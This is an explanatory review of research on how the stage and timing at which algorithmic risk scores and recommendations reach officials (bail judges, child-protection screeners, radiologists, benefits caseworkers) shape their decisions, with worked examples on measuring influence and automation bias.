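# How the placement of algorithmic decision-support output in workflows affects its influence on decisions

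## What placement means and how influence is measured

Decision-support systems are computer programs that inform or advise a person but leave the decision to them. Courts use them to estimate whether someone under arrest will miss a court date, welfare offices to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. The programs range from short point scores that could be added up by hand to machine-learning models, including language models that summarise a file. Each produces an *output*, which may be a score, label, ranking, recommended action, alert, summary or draft. The *official* is the person who then decides the case, whether a judge, caseworker, immigration officer or, in medical studies, a clinician.

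An output's influence on an official's decision depends partly on its *placement*, meaning the stage, moment and form in which it reaches the official and the steps the official must take in response. Accuracy alone does not determine influence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk-assessment tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that even a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely disregard it.

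### One claim, from intake to decision

Suppose a tenant loses a job and applies for housing benefit, attaching payslips and a lease. A program can read these documents on arrival and mark the application complete or incomplete. The next step is triage, which means sorting cases so that some get more or earlier human attention than others. A risk score used at this step can send the claim to a fast queue or to a fraud investigator, and the caseworker who opens it may never learn that a score put it there.

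When the caseworker opens the file, a machine-written summary may appear above the documents. An alert that the declared rent differs from the rent on an earlier claim may interrupt the reading, or the system may show nothing until the caseworker asks. The model's estimate can arrive before or after the caseworker forms a view, as a prediction (a 70% chance that the income figure is wrong) or a recommendation (refuse the claim). Overriding the output may require one click, a written reason, or a supervisor's signature. At the end, a language model may draft the decision letter, so that one possible outcome is already written up.

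The same 70% could enter at several of these points, and its weight in the decision may differ at each. More weight helps the tenant when the output is right and hurts the tenant when it is wrong.

### Agreement is not influence

*Influence* is the difference between the decisions officials make with the output and those they would have made without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express this as a comparison between what a human decides alone and what a human decides with the machine's advice. Researchers can observe only one of these decisions in any single case.

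Offices often settle for the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the official departs from the recommendation, because their logs contain it. The rate is easy to compute but also easy to misread. An official who never sees a model's recommendation can still reach the same conclusion, because both rely on the same recorded facts. A judge and a bail tool both have the defendant's age, charges and record, though the judge also sees things the tool cannot detect, such as signs of remorse, and may react to things that should not matter.

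Say that officials decide 100 claims without seeing a tool's recommendations, and their decisions match those hidden recommendations 80 times. Another 100 comparable claims go to officials who can see the recommendations, and now the match is 88. The override rate is 12%, and a critic might call that rubber-stamping. But 80 of the 88 matches would have happened anyway. The tool moved 8 decisions, which is 40% of the 20 that were open to change. (Strictly, 8 is a net figure. If seeing the tool also drove three officials away from a recommendation they would otherwise have matched, it must have pulled eleven the other way.)

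*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using interim data from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The judge received the assessment in randomly selected hearings, but the researchers had the recommendation for every hearing. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of 943 cases without the assessment and 75.5% of 948 cases with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is the assessment's influence, which could not be calculated from the 75.5% alone. It is equivalent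 to a little under a fifth of the 30.1% disagreement rate without the assessment.

The counts from this trial also show that an overall rate can hide a tool's influence. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge's use of it rose from 43% without the assessment to 52% with it; where the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge's use of cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes nearly offset each other, so the overall cash bail rate was 25.2% without the assessment and 25.6% with it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data on the same instrument, reported suggestive evidence of another offsetting pattern, with fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky.

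Influence is also a separate matter from improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment left the judge's rate of misclassification unchanged.

Randomised access gives the cleanest measure of influence, because on average the two sets of cases differ only in whether the official saw the output. If cases are randomised rather than officials, a judge who sees the tool's output in one hearing may carry habits formed with it into hearings without it, which would make the measured influence too small. Without randomisation, researchers compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced, as Stevenson did for bail in Kentucky, and must then argue that nothing else changed in the meantime.

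### Measuring a change of mind

Laboratory researchers usually use the judge-advisor design instead, in which one person (the "judge", whatever the task) answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this kind of step-by-step protocol in 20 of them. Four used a concurrent protocol, in which participants see the advice from the start, and some used both.

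For yes-or-no decisions, the design gives a *switching rate*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the advised answer. If a caseworker's first view differs from the output in 40 claims and the caseworker switches in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes cases of initial agreement because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the advice or already thought the same thing.

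For numerical judgements the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A caseworker estimates a 20% chance of an overpayment, sees an output of 60%, and revises the estimate to 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, meaning the caseworker moved a quarter of the way to the output. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. For example, a move from 20 to 26 after advice of 22 gives a weight of 3. The weight also doesn't measure whether the decision changed. The move from 20% to 30% triggers an investigation if the office investigates every claim above 25%, but has no effect on the claimant if the cut-off is 50%.

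Both measures require a first answer, so the experimenter has to use a *judgement-first* workflow, in which the official records a provisional view before seeing the output. Many offices use an *advice-first* workflow, with the output on screen from the beginning. A switching rate from the laboratory may therefore describe a workflow that the office doesn't use, and experiments on order test how much this matters. People also change their answers simply because they are asked twice, so a careful study includes a group that gets a second look without advice.

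Neither number separates good changes of mind from bad ones. *Overreliance* means following output that is wrong when one's own judgement would have been right, and *underreliance* means rejecting output that is right when one's own judgement is wrong. Some researchers use the terms more loosely. Raees and Papangelis count any acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance, even by people who would have made the same mistake unaided. The stricter definitions require knowing what a person answered before seeing the advice. Von Felten and colleagues use them to compute two rates, both of which would be 1 for a perfect user: how often people keep their answer when they are right and the advice is wrong, and how often they switch when they are wrong and the advice is right.

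Even when participants give no answer before seeing the advice, splitting the data by whether the advice was correct can change the conclusions. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvres 75.3% of the time when the aid was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. The difference indicates that they noticed some of its errors.

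### Why people follow or reject an output

Over- and underreliance describe what happened in a case, while several other terms name possible causes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to use automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and Skitka's definition of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an output because a machine produced it. *Anchoring* is the influence of the first figure or opinion a person encounters on their later judgement. A colleague's guess can cause anchoring as well as a machine's output can, so an experiment that compares a machine's score with no score cannot distinguish automation bias from anchoring.

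Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, whereas reliance is behaviour. People's trust does not always match their reliance, and did not in the experiment that shaped much of the early research on automation bias.

### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short trials. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Over 100 events, the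 aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Failing to notice a problem because the aid has not flagged it is called an *error of omission*. An *error of commission* is following a wrong instruction from the aid despite evidence against it. Students did this for 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

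Only the omission result has a true control group, and the difference between the groups puts the aid's influence at 38 percentage points. The 65% is a compliance rate, because the unaided students had no false instructions to follow, although they probably would not have pressed those buttons unprompted. Across all 100 events, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Skitka and her co-authors write in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which holds for the events the aid missed.

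The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right about 94% of the time. Blind trust in the aid therefore does not explain the errors well. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission.

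Students using a joystick work in very different conditions from staff in a welfare office, and the experimental setting probably favoured the effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, links the related problem of complacency to conditions in which several tasks compete for attention. Professional experience offers at most partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The system was simulated, and it erred on 12 of 40 cases after an opening run of ten correct ones, so the size of the drop may be different in a hospital.

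### Three Dutch experiments with a human comparison

Public officials might behave differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* with three survey experiments in the Netherlands, two on citizens and one on 1,345 civil servants. Participants acted as school board members deciding which two of three new teachers to keep after a trial period. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate.

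The two sources always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions had the best one. Following the score meant dismissing that teacher. If people defer to machines because they are machines, they should be more likely to dismiss that teacher when the score comes from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
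|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in either group. The differences among citizens are small enough to be chance, and the difference among civil servants is statistically significant but in the opposite direction from automation bias (odds ratio 0.54, p = 0.006). The abstract is easy to misread on this point, because they write there that the civil-servant study supports their "prior findings as to automation bias", and those findings were that there was none.

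In the second group of citizens, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent followed the score when the low-scoring teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, against 8.6% when the name was typically Dutch. The pattern was no stronger for algorithmic scores than for human ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call it *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Among civil servants the pattern reversed, and 5.0% followed the score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher against 8.3% for the Dutch one.

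The timing of that last survey complicates both results. It ran in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag high-risk applicants. A third of the civil servants cited the case when asked about algorithms in government. Among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between machine and human advice was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and compatible with no difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc read the civil servants' answers mainly as a sincere reaction to the scandal, but allow that people on a government-linked panel may have given the answers they thought respectable.

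The Dutch results differ from those of the flight simulator partly because the two experiments test different things. The Dutch design compares two labels on the same score and has no group without a score, so it isolates deference to machines and cannot measure influence as defined above. If both scores had swayed half the participants, the comparison would still have shown no automation bias. In fact, only about one in ten citizens followed either score, so neither can have decided many dismissals. The tasks also differed in that the students had to look away from the joystick to check a gauge, while the board members had the contrary evidence in the next column of a small table. Automation bias includes both failing to check other evidence and checking it but deferring to the machine anyway. A survey that sets all the evidence side by side can detect only the second.

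Short hypothetical cases like these, known as vignettes, have further limits as a guide to real workflows. Participants decide once, without a queue or a supervisor, and no real teacher loses a job. Nobody in the survey had months of experience with a tool that was nearly always right, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that such experience could make officials more deferential. People's questionnaire answers can also differ from what they do at work. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the same pilots later said that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

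The Dutch experiments did not vary placement. Every participant saw the score and the written evaluation together, at the moment of decision. In the benefits scandal, the output came much earlier, when the algorithm selected applicants for tax staff to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination in both the automated selection and the individual investigations. A vignette that begins with three teachers in a table omits this selection step, because the researcher has already chosen the cases.

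## The stage of the case at which the output arrives

An output can arrive before any official has opened the case, while officials are deciding whether to pursue it, or during an investigation. The stage affects how many cases the output can influence, how much the official already knows when it arrives, and whether anyone will look at the case again afterwards. At triage, unlike at later stages, an output can settle a case by keeping it from reaching an official.

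### Cases that nobody opens

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims and would refuse 200 of them if it knew all the facts. Staff cannot read every claim, so a tool flags 1,000 for review and the agency pays the remaining 9,000 automatically. The flagged group contains 140 of the 200 bad claims, and reviewers catch 90% of those, or 126.

That leaves 74 bad claims that the agency pays. Reviewers opened 14 of them and let them through, and more time or better training might have caught some. Nobody opened the other 60, and no change to the review of flagged claims can recover them. In general:

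share of bad cases found = share of bad cases flagged × share of those that reviewers catch

Here that is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and perfect reviewers would raise it only to 0.70.

The tool may still be worth using. In a random 1,000 claims, the same reviewers would find 18 of about 20 bad ones. If the agency had enough staff to read all 10,000 claims, it would find 180. Using the tool leads to 108 more findings than random checks and 54 fewer than full review, so its value depends on which of these the agency would otherwise have done.

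Override rates are even harder to interpret here than at the moment of decision. If reviewers make no false findings, they clear 874 of the 1,000 flagged claims. Counting each cleared claim as an override would give an override rate of 87%, which would suggest that staff ignored the tool, even though the tool alone had settled nine in ten claims. The agency could also truthfully say that a person makes every refusal.

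The agency will have trouble learning that the 60 exist, because a fraudulent claim that nobody checks looks the same in the records as an honest one. It can review unflagged claims at random, but a sample of 900 would contain only about six fraudulent ones, compared with 140 in a flagged group of nearly the same size. Managers who have to show results will be tempted to drop these random reviews. If they do, and the agency retrains the tool only on reviewed claims, the next version will be trained on cases that the previous version selected.

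Triage also concentrates the burden of checking on the people it flags. The flagged group includes 860 honest claimants, who wait longer and answer questions that other claimants are not asked. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the honest claims they read, all 43 people wrongly refused come from this group, however impartial the reviewers are. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, nationality influenced whom staff checked, so even fair checks would have fallen more heavily on some nationalities.

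### A score that decides whether there is a second look

An agency can also save work by having fewer people read a case, without dropping any case unread. Northampton County, Pennsylvania, has used a score this way for reports of child abuse and neglect, according to the LehighValleyNews.com article *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*. A screener first reads each report without seeing a score and decides whether it needs further action. A supervisor must approve every decision not to investigate, and runs each of those files through a model that gives a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 8 or lower, the supervisor doesn't have to read the file and the county drops the matter.

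The county called this "quality assurance". The score affects only reports that a screener has already rejected, so a child who needs an investigation is missed only if the screener and the score are both wrong. This is much safer than letting the score determine the outcome alone, provided the two tend to make different mistakes. Children with little recorded history may be the most likely to be missed, because the model relies on factors such as previous removals and earlier referrals.

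Researchers in Sweden have tested a similar arrangement on a large scale in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the country's breast-screening programme. The trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to a workflow in which software first scored the examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

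In the earlier example, such a rule could assign one reviewer to each of the 9,000 unflagged cases and two to each of the 1,000 flagged ones. That makes 11,000 readings, 45% fewer than the 20,000 needed if two reviewers read every case. If every reviewer catches 90% of the bad cases they read, including those a first reviewer missed, they find 54 of the 60 unflagged bad cases and about 139 of the 140 flagged ones. That is about 193 in total, compared with 198 if two reviewers read every case.

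MASAI's actual saving was almost the same, a 44.2% reduction in reading workload according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But radiologists found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), with no significant increase in false positives.

Fewer readings cannot by themselves explain more cancers found. The likely reason is that the software had a second role, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* mentions: besides sorting the examinations, it gave the radiologists decision support while they read. A radiologist who opens an examination with a score of 10 also knows that it is one of the suspicious ones. MASAI tested the whole package against standard practice, so the 29% increase is not an estimate of what triage does. (Other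 trials have used AI as an independent reader whose result the radiologists do not see, which is a different design.)

A higher detection rate does not prove that screening is better, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the number randomised as 105,934. That works out to roughly 82 women with AI and 93 without.

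*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% difference was not statistically significant. The trial still met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI than in the control group, where it was 73.8%, according to epocrates. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI workflow cleared healthy women just as reliably.

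A woman whose cancer the screening missed will usually become ill, and a doctor will diagnose her whatever score the software gave. The researchers could therefore use these interval cancers to count the misses in both groups. Benefits agencies cannot count missed fraud this way, because a fraudulent claim that nobody checked produces no such signal.

MASAI's result supports having at least one person read every examination, so it does not justify leaving low-scoring ones unread. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening in Norwegian data. Leaving all lower-scoring examinations unread would have missed the other 13%. A newer version raised the figure to 93.5% but did no better on interval cancers, giving its top score to 44.5% of them, compared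 with 45.0% for the older version.

### Scores at the screening meeting

Child protection agencies in the United States make several decisions about each family. Staff first decide whether to screen a report in, which sends someone to the family, or screen it out, which usually ends the matter. An investigator then decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, whether to offer services and, in extreme cases, whether to seek the child's removal to foster care. Some agencies now give staff a risk score from 1 to 20 at the screening stage.

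*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a score with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to go through new reports. One member read out the full account of the call. Then someone, typically the supervisor, looked up the report in the tool and read the score to the group. The team deliberated until everyone agreed on a response. For families in the control group, the same screen showed no score. The investigators who later visited families did not have access to the tool.

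The team received the score only at screening, after the allegation and before the discussion. The score estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection. The team already had access to nearly all the information behind it, so the tool mainly provided a summary. Because the allegation was not an input, a child could have a high score and a trivial allegation, or a score of 1 and an allegation that state law required the county to investigate. Managers trained staff on such examples before the trial.

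Using the tool was voluntary. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available, and may have looked it up in others without recording it.

Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also lowered Grimon and Mills's index of harm, which combines six kinds of hospital contact that can indicate abuse or neglect, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, a gap about nine times as large as this reduction.

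The p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and although the researchers specified the six outcomes in advance, they did not specify how to combine them. A more striking result, a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index, was not pre-registered. On the other hand, the hospital records stop in June 2022, three months after the trial ended, so there was little time for harm to show up among children reported late. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.06, among children reported in the first year.

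The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who later suffered harm and away from children in better health, not by following the score. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. In their discussion notes, teams with the score wrote more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports, which may explain the shift. Grimon and Mills think the score relieved teams of digging through the family's history and let them weigh the new allegation against it. An agency that measured influence by agreement with the score would have missed most of the score's effect.

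The trial also found that teams with access to the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children. Black children made up only 3.6% of the sample, about 170 children, so this result is much less certain than the results for the whole sample.

A second study examined a score shown at the same stage and found weaker effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Screening teams had an hour for up to four reports. Because of a limitation in the county's software, teams could display the score in morning sessions but not afternoon ones, which created something close to a natural experiment.

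When the score was available, the share of referrals that teams screened in was 3.6 percentage points lower (standard error 1.1). Haim and Vaithianathan attribute the reduction to low-risk referrals. After adjustment for the supervisor, the type of allegation and the date, the share screened in fell by an estimated 3.7 points in the lowest risk category, but the standard error was 2.3, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. The adjusted estimates for high-risk referrals imply a rise of about 5 points. The difference between referrals where teams used the score and those where they did not was larger, at 6.3 points, but teams chose when to look at the score and may have done so in cases that already differed.

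The design is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a difference-in-differences analysis there, which compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived. In their discussion of limitations, they explain that they could not do this because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating morning and afternoon sessions before the launch. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, so the simplest comparison points in the opposite direction from the main result. Morning and afternoon sessions also received somewhat different kinds of reports. The study is reasonable evidence that the score did not transform screening in this county, but weak evidence on whether it raised or lowered the screening rate.

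Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, although they give no separate estimates for early and late periods. Teams opened the score more often over time, so disuse doesn't explain the fading. Staff might have already learned what they could from the score, or they might have kept opening it but given it less weight. The model could also have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. If staff have learned from the tool, the fading is harmless, but if they are reading the score out of habit, the agency is paying for a tool that no longer has any effect.

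Transcripts of staff discussions also support the finding of limited influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and did not account for context, and they rarely changed the decision to match the score. Wildeman found no principled objection to algorithms among them. Their explanation for the conflicts was partly correct for tools like the two above, which cannot take the current allegation into account.

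### Allegheny County and the wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016, and an error in the tool gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do with wrong scores. For each child involved in a report, the tool predicts the risk of a further report and the risk of placement outside the home. The call worker who handles the report sees only the highest of these scores. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool adds a mandatory screen-in flag. Despite the flag's name, the worker can still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

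The software also defaults to screening a report out when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven years old, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, which the county published in 2024. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the county's investigators do not see the score. Its direct influence therefore stops at screening.

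In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 referrals from before the launch with 10,946 from after it, leaving out reports that the law required the county to investigate. They calculated what the tool would have shown for the earlier referrals. Among referrals that met the criteria for the mandatory flag, the screen-in rate rose from 65% to 77%. Among the rest, it fell from 61% to 49%. The gap grew from 4 percentage points to 28, while the overall rate changed much less, from 63% to 57%.

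A comparison over time could reflect some other change at the hotline, but no similar shift occurred between 2015 and the first half of 2016, before the tool arrived. The change was also concentrated in the group that qualified for the flag, and in the main statistical model, workers did not become more responsive to the score in general. Allegheny's tool thus moved screening decisions towards its predictions more clearly than the scores in the two western counties did. The default may be one reason, since neither western county required a supervisor's approval to override a high score.

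The error came from database queries that wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. A family's past contact with the county could be left out of the calculation, making the score too low, while other scores were too high. Most errors were small. Fogliato and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

Workers mostly did not follow the tool when its output was wrong. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that workers would screen the report in were about 1.7 times as high as for reports with the same correct score and no error. The families were also more likely to go on to receive services, so these investigations were not needless. When the tool wrongly omitted a mandatory flag, workers screened in about as many reports as when the flag appeared.

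Fogliato and colleagues cannot tell from the data whether the workers spotted the errors. The glitch did not occur at random, and the affected families may have been in more danger than others with the same correct score. If so, workers who paid attention only to the call would have screened them in more often without noticing anything wrong with the score. Fogliato and colleagues can, however, rule out that staff simply did what the displayed score implied.

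The stage at which the score arrived probably helped workers disagree with it. They had heard the allegation, and they could look up the family's records in the same data system, where the history missing from the calculation was still visible. They also had experience screening without a score. If the same zeros had entered a system that discarded low-scoring reports before anyone read them, nobody would have been able to disagree.

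However, when the tool displayed a flag by mistake, workers screened in the report more often than similar reports without a flag, and the families they screened in seemed less likely to need services. There were only 41 such cases, and the increase in screen-ins (p = 0.02) did not meet the stricter 0.01 threshold that Fogliato and colleagues had chosen. This is at most weak evidence that people resist a wrong number more easily than a wrong default.

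Fogliato and colleagues also estimated that if the tool had decided alone, screening in the same proportion of reports, it would have screened in 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. When workers made the decisions, the figures were 62% and 53%. The gap was therefore smaller with workers deciding, at 9 percentage points instead of 15, but most of it remained.

### Scores that reach supervisors

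In the Colorado trial and in Allegheny, the score reached the people making the first decision about a report. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation in which supervisors received the score instead. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, the county that used scores to decide which rejected reports supervisors had to read. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

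Exactly when supervisors saw the score is unclear. Baron and colleagues describe supervisors who "decide which cases need closer scrutiny" and who received the score alongside the standard case records. This could refer to the quality-assurance step, where a high score would prompt a supervisor to read a report that the screener had rejected and perhaps reopen it. It could also refer to the oversight of ongoing investigations, which would fit the paper's subtitle, *Experimental Evidence from Child-Protection Investigations*. Either arrangement could increase placements among high-scoring children, so the results do not show which one was used. The trial is good evidence that a score can change supervisors' decisions, but not about the effect of presenting it at a particular stage.

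The pattern differs from the one in Colorado, where access to the score brought no increase in investigations or services for high-scoring children. A supervisor's role might explain the difference, because someone choosing which of many files deserve more attention can use a ranking directly, whereas a team discussing one family needs to know what to do about that family. But other differences between the counties could equally explain it.

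There is less evidence on tools that clearly operate after screening, and the results are more mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan describe two such studies, neither of which was a randomised trial. Parker and colleagues found that, within the same state, investigations of poorer families increased in some counties and disparities fell in others. Eiermann, using aggregate data from 121 counties, found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, though gaps between racial groups narrowed.

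### Why the studies cannot settle which stage matters most

The four main child protection studies come from different places, as far as anyone can tell from the published descriptions.

| Study | Place and period | Who saw the score, and when | How access varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Colorado county, November 2020 to March 2022 | Screening team, after hearing the allegation | At random, by household |
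| Haim and Vaithianathan | Western US county, October 2020 to September 2023 | Screening team, from December 2021 | Morning or afternoon session |
| Baron and colleagues | Northampton County, Pennsylvania, 14 months | Supervisors, at an unspecified moment | At random |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, January 2015 to December 2017 | Call worker, when screening | Before or after the launch |

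Only the two unnamed counties could be the same, and that is very unlikely. Haim and Vaithianathan's county launched its tool more than a year after Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial began. In its records, 17% of the children are identified as Black, compared with 3.6% in the Colorado trial. The Colorado county is not Douglas County either, which Grimon and Mills list separately as an earlier user of a similar tool. Douglas County had its own year-long randomised trial from February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Wildeman's abstract does not name the agency that the transcripts came from, so they could come from one of these counties.

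The tools are related, however. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in New Zealand, built the one in Grimon and Mills's county and the earlier versions in Allegheny and Douglas counties. The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* reports that Northampton commissioned its tool from the same centre. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon sessions. The results are therefore better evidence about one family of scores than about prediction in child protection generally.

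None of these trials randomised the stage. Each compared having a score with not having one at the stage the county had chosen, and the counties differed in many other ways. The Colorado agency investigated about 30% of reports, Haim and Vaithianathan's county 42%, and Allegheny more than half of those its staff had discretion over. Groups made the decision in the western counties, while an individual call worker made it in Allegheny, which also had a default that the others did not. The researchers also measured different outcomes, from screening rates to hospital admissions. Any of these differences could explain a gap between two studies that looks like an effect of stage.

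A direct test would randomly assign incoming reports to four groups, with the score available at screening, during the investigation, at both stages or at neither. Researchers would have to compare outcomes for every child reported, including those whose reports staff screened out, because a score at screening changes which families are investigated. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. This test would not face that obstacle, since a person would make the decision in all four groups.

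## Showing the output before or after the official forms a view

At any stage, an official can see the output before or after forming a view of the case. Researchers can randomise this order more easily than the stage, because the official decides the same question from the same documents either way. Several have done so, and their results conflict on whether officials decide better when they have to commit to a view first.

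### Two ways to decide one claim

Suppose a model puts the chance of a wrong income figure in the tenant's housing benefit claim at 70%. In an advice-first workflow, the caseworker opens the file and sees the 70% next to the payslips. The caseworker then reads as much of the file as seems necessary and decides whether to accept the output.

In a judgement-first workflow, the system hides the output until the caseworker has read the payslips and the lease and recorded a provisional view, for example that the income figure is right. The system then shows the 70%. The caseworker can go back to the documents before keeping or changing that view, and the last answer entered is the decision.

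Governments usually show officials the algorithm's advice before the officials form their own view, according to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Their example is RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to estimate prison inmates' risk of reoffending. The system assesses the inmate, and the official confirms or modifies the assessment without stating a separate view. Officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, though an override rate alone does not show how much the system influences their decisions.

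When caseworkers see the output first, they may anchor on the 70% and adjust from it, often by too little. They may also search less, because already having a plausible answer gives them less reason to compare the payslips with the bank statements, and so they may never find the evidence against it.

Having officials judge first protects their first reading from both effects, but their own answer can then become an anchor too. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022; separate from the Allegheny study, which Fogliato also worked on) lists several reasons from psychology why people resist revising a decision. They dislike abandoning work they have already done, they favour evidence for what they already believe, and reopening a finished case takes effort, much as returning to an interrupted task does.

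### Following the tool less often is not always an improvement

If these mechanisms work as described, officials will follow the output less often when they form a view before seeing it. Whether their decisions improve depends on which outputs they stop following.

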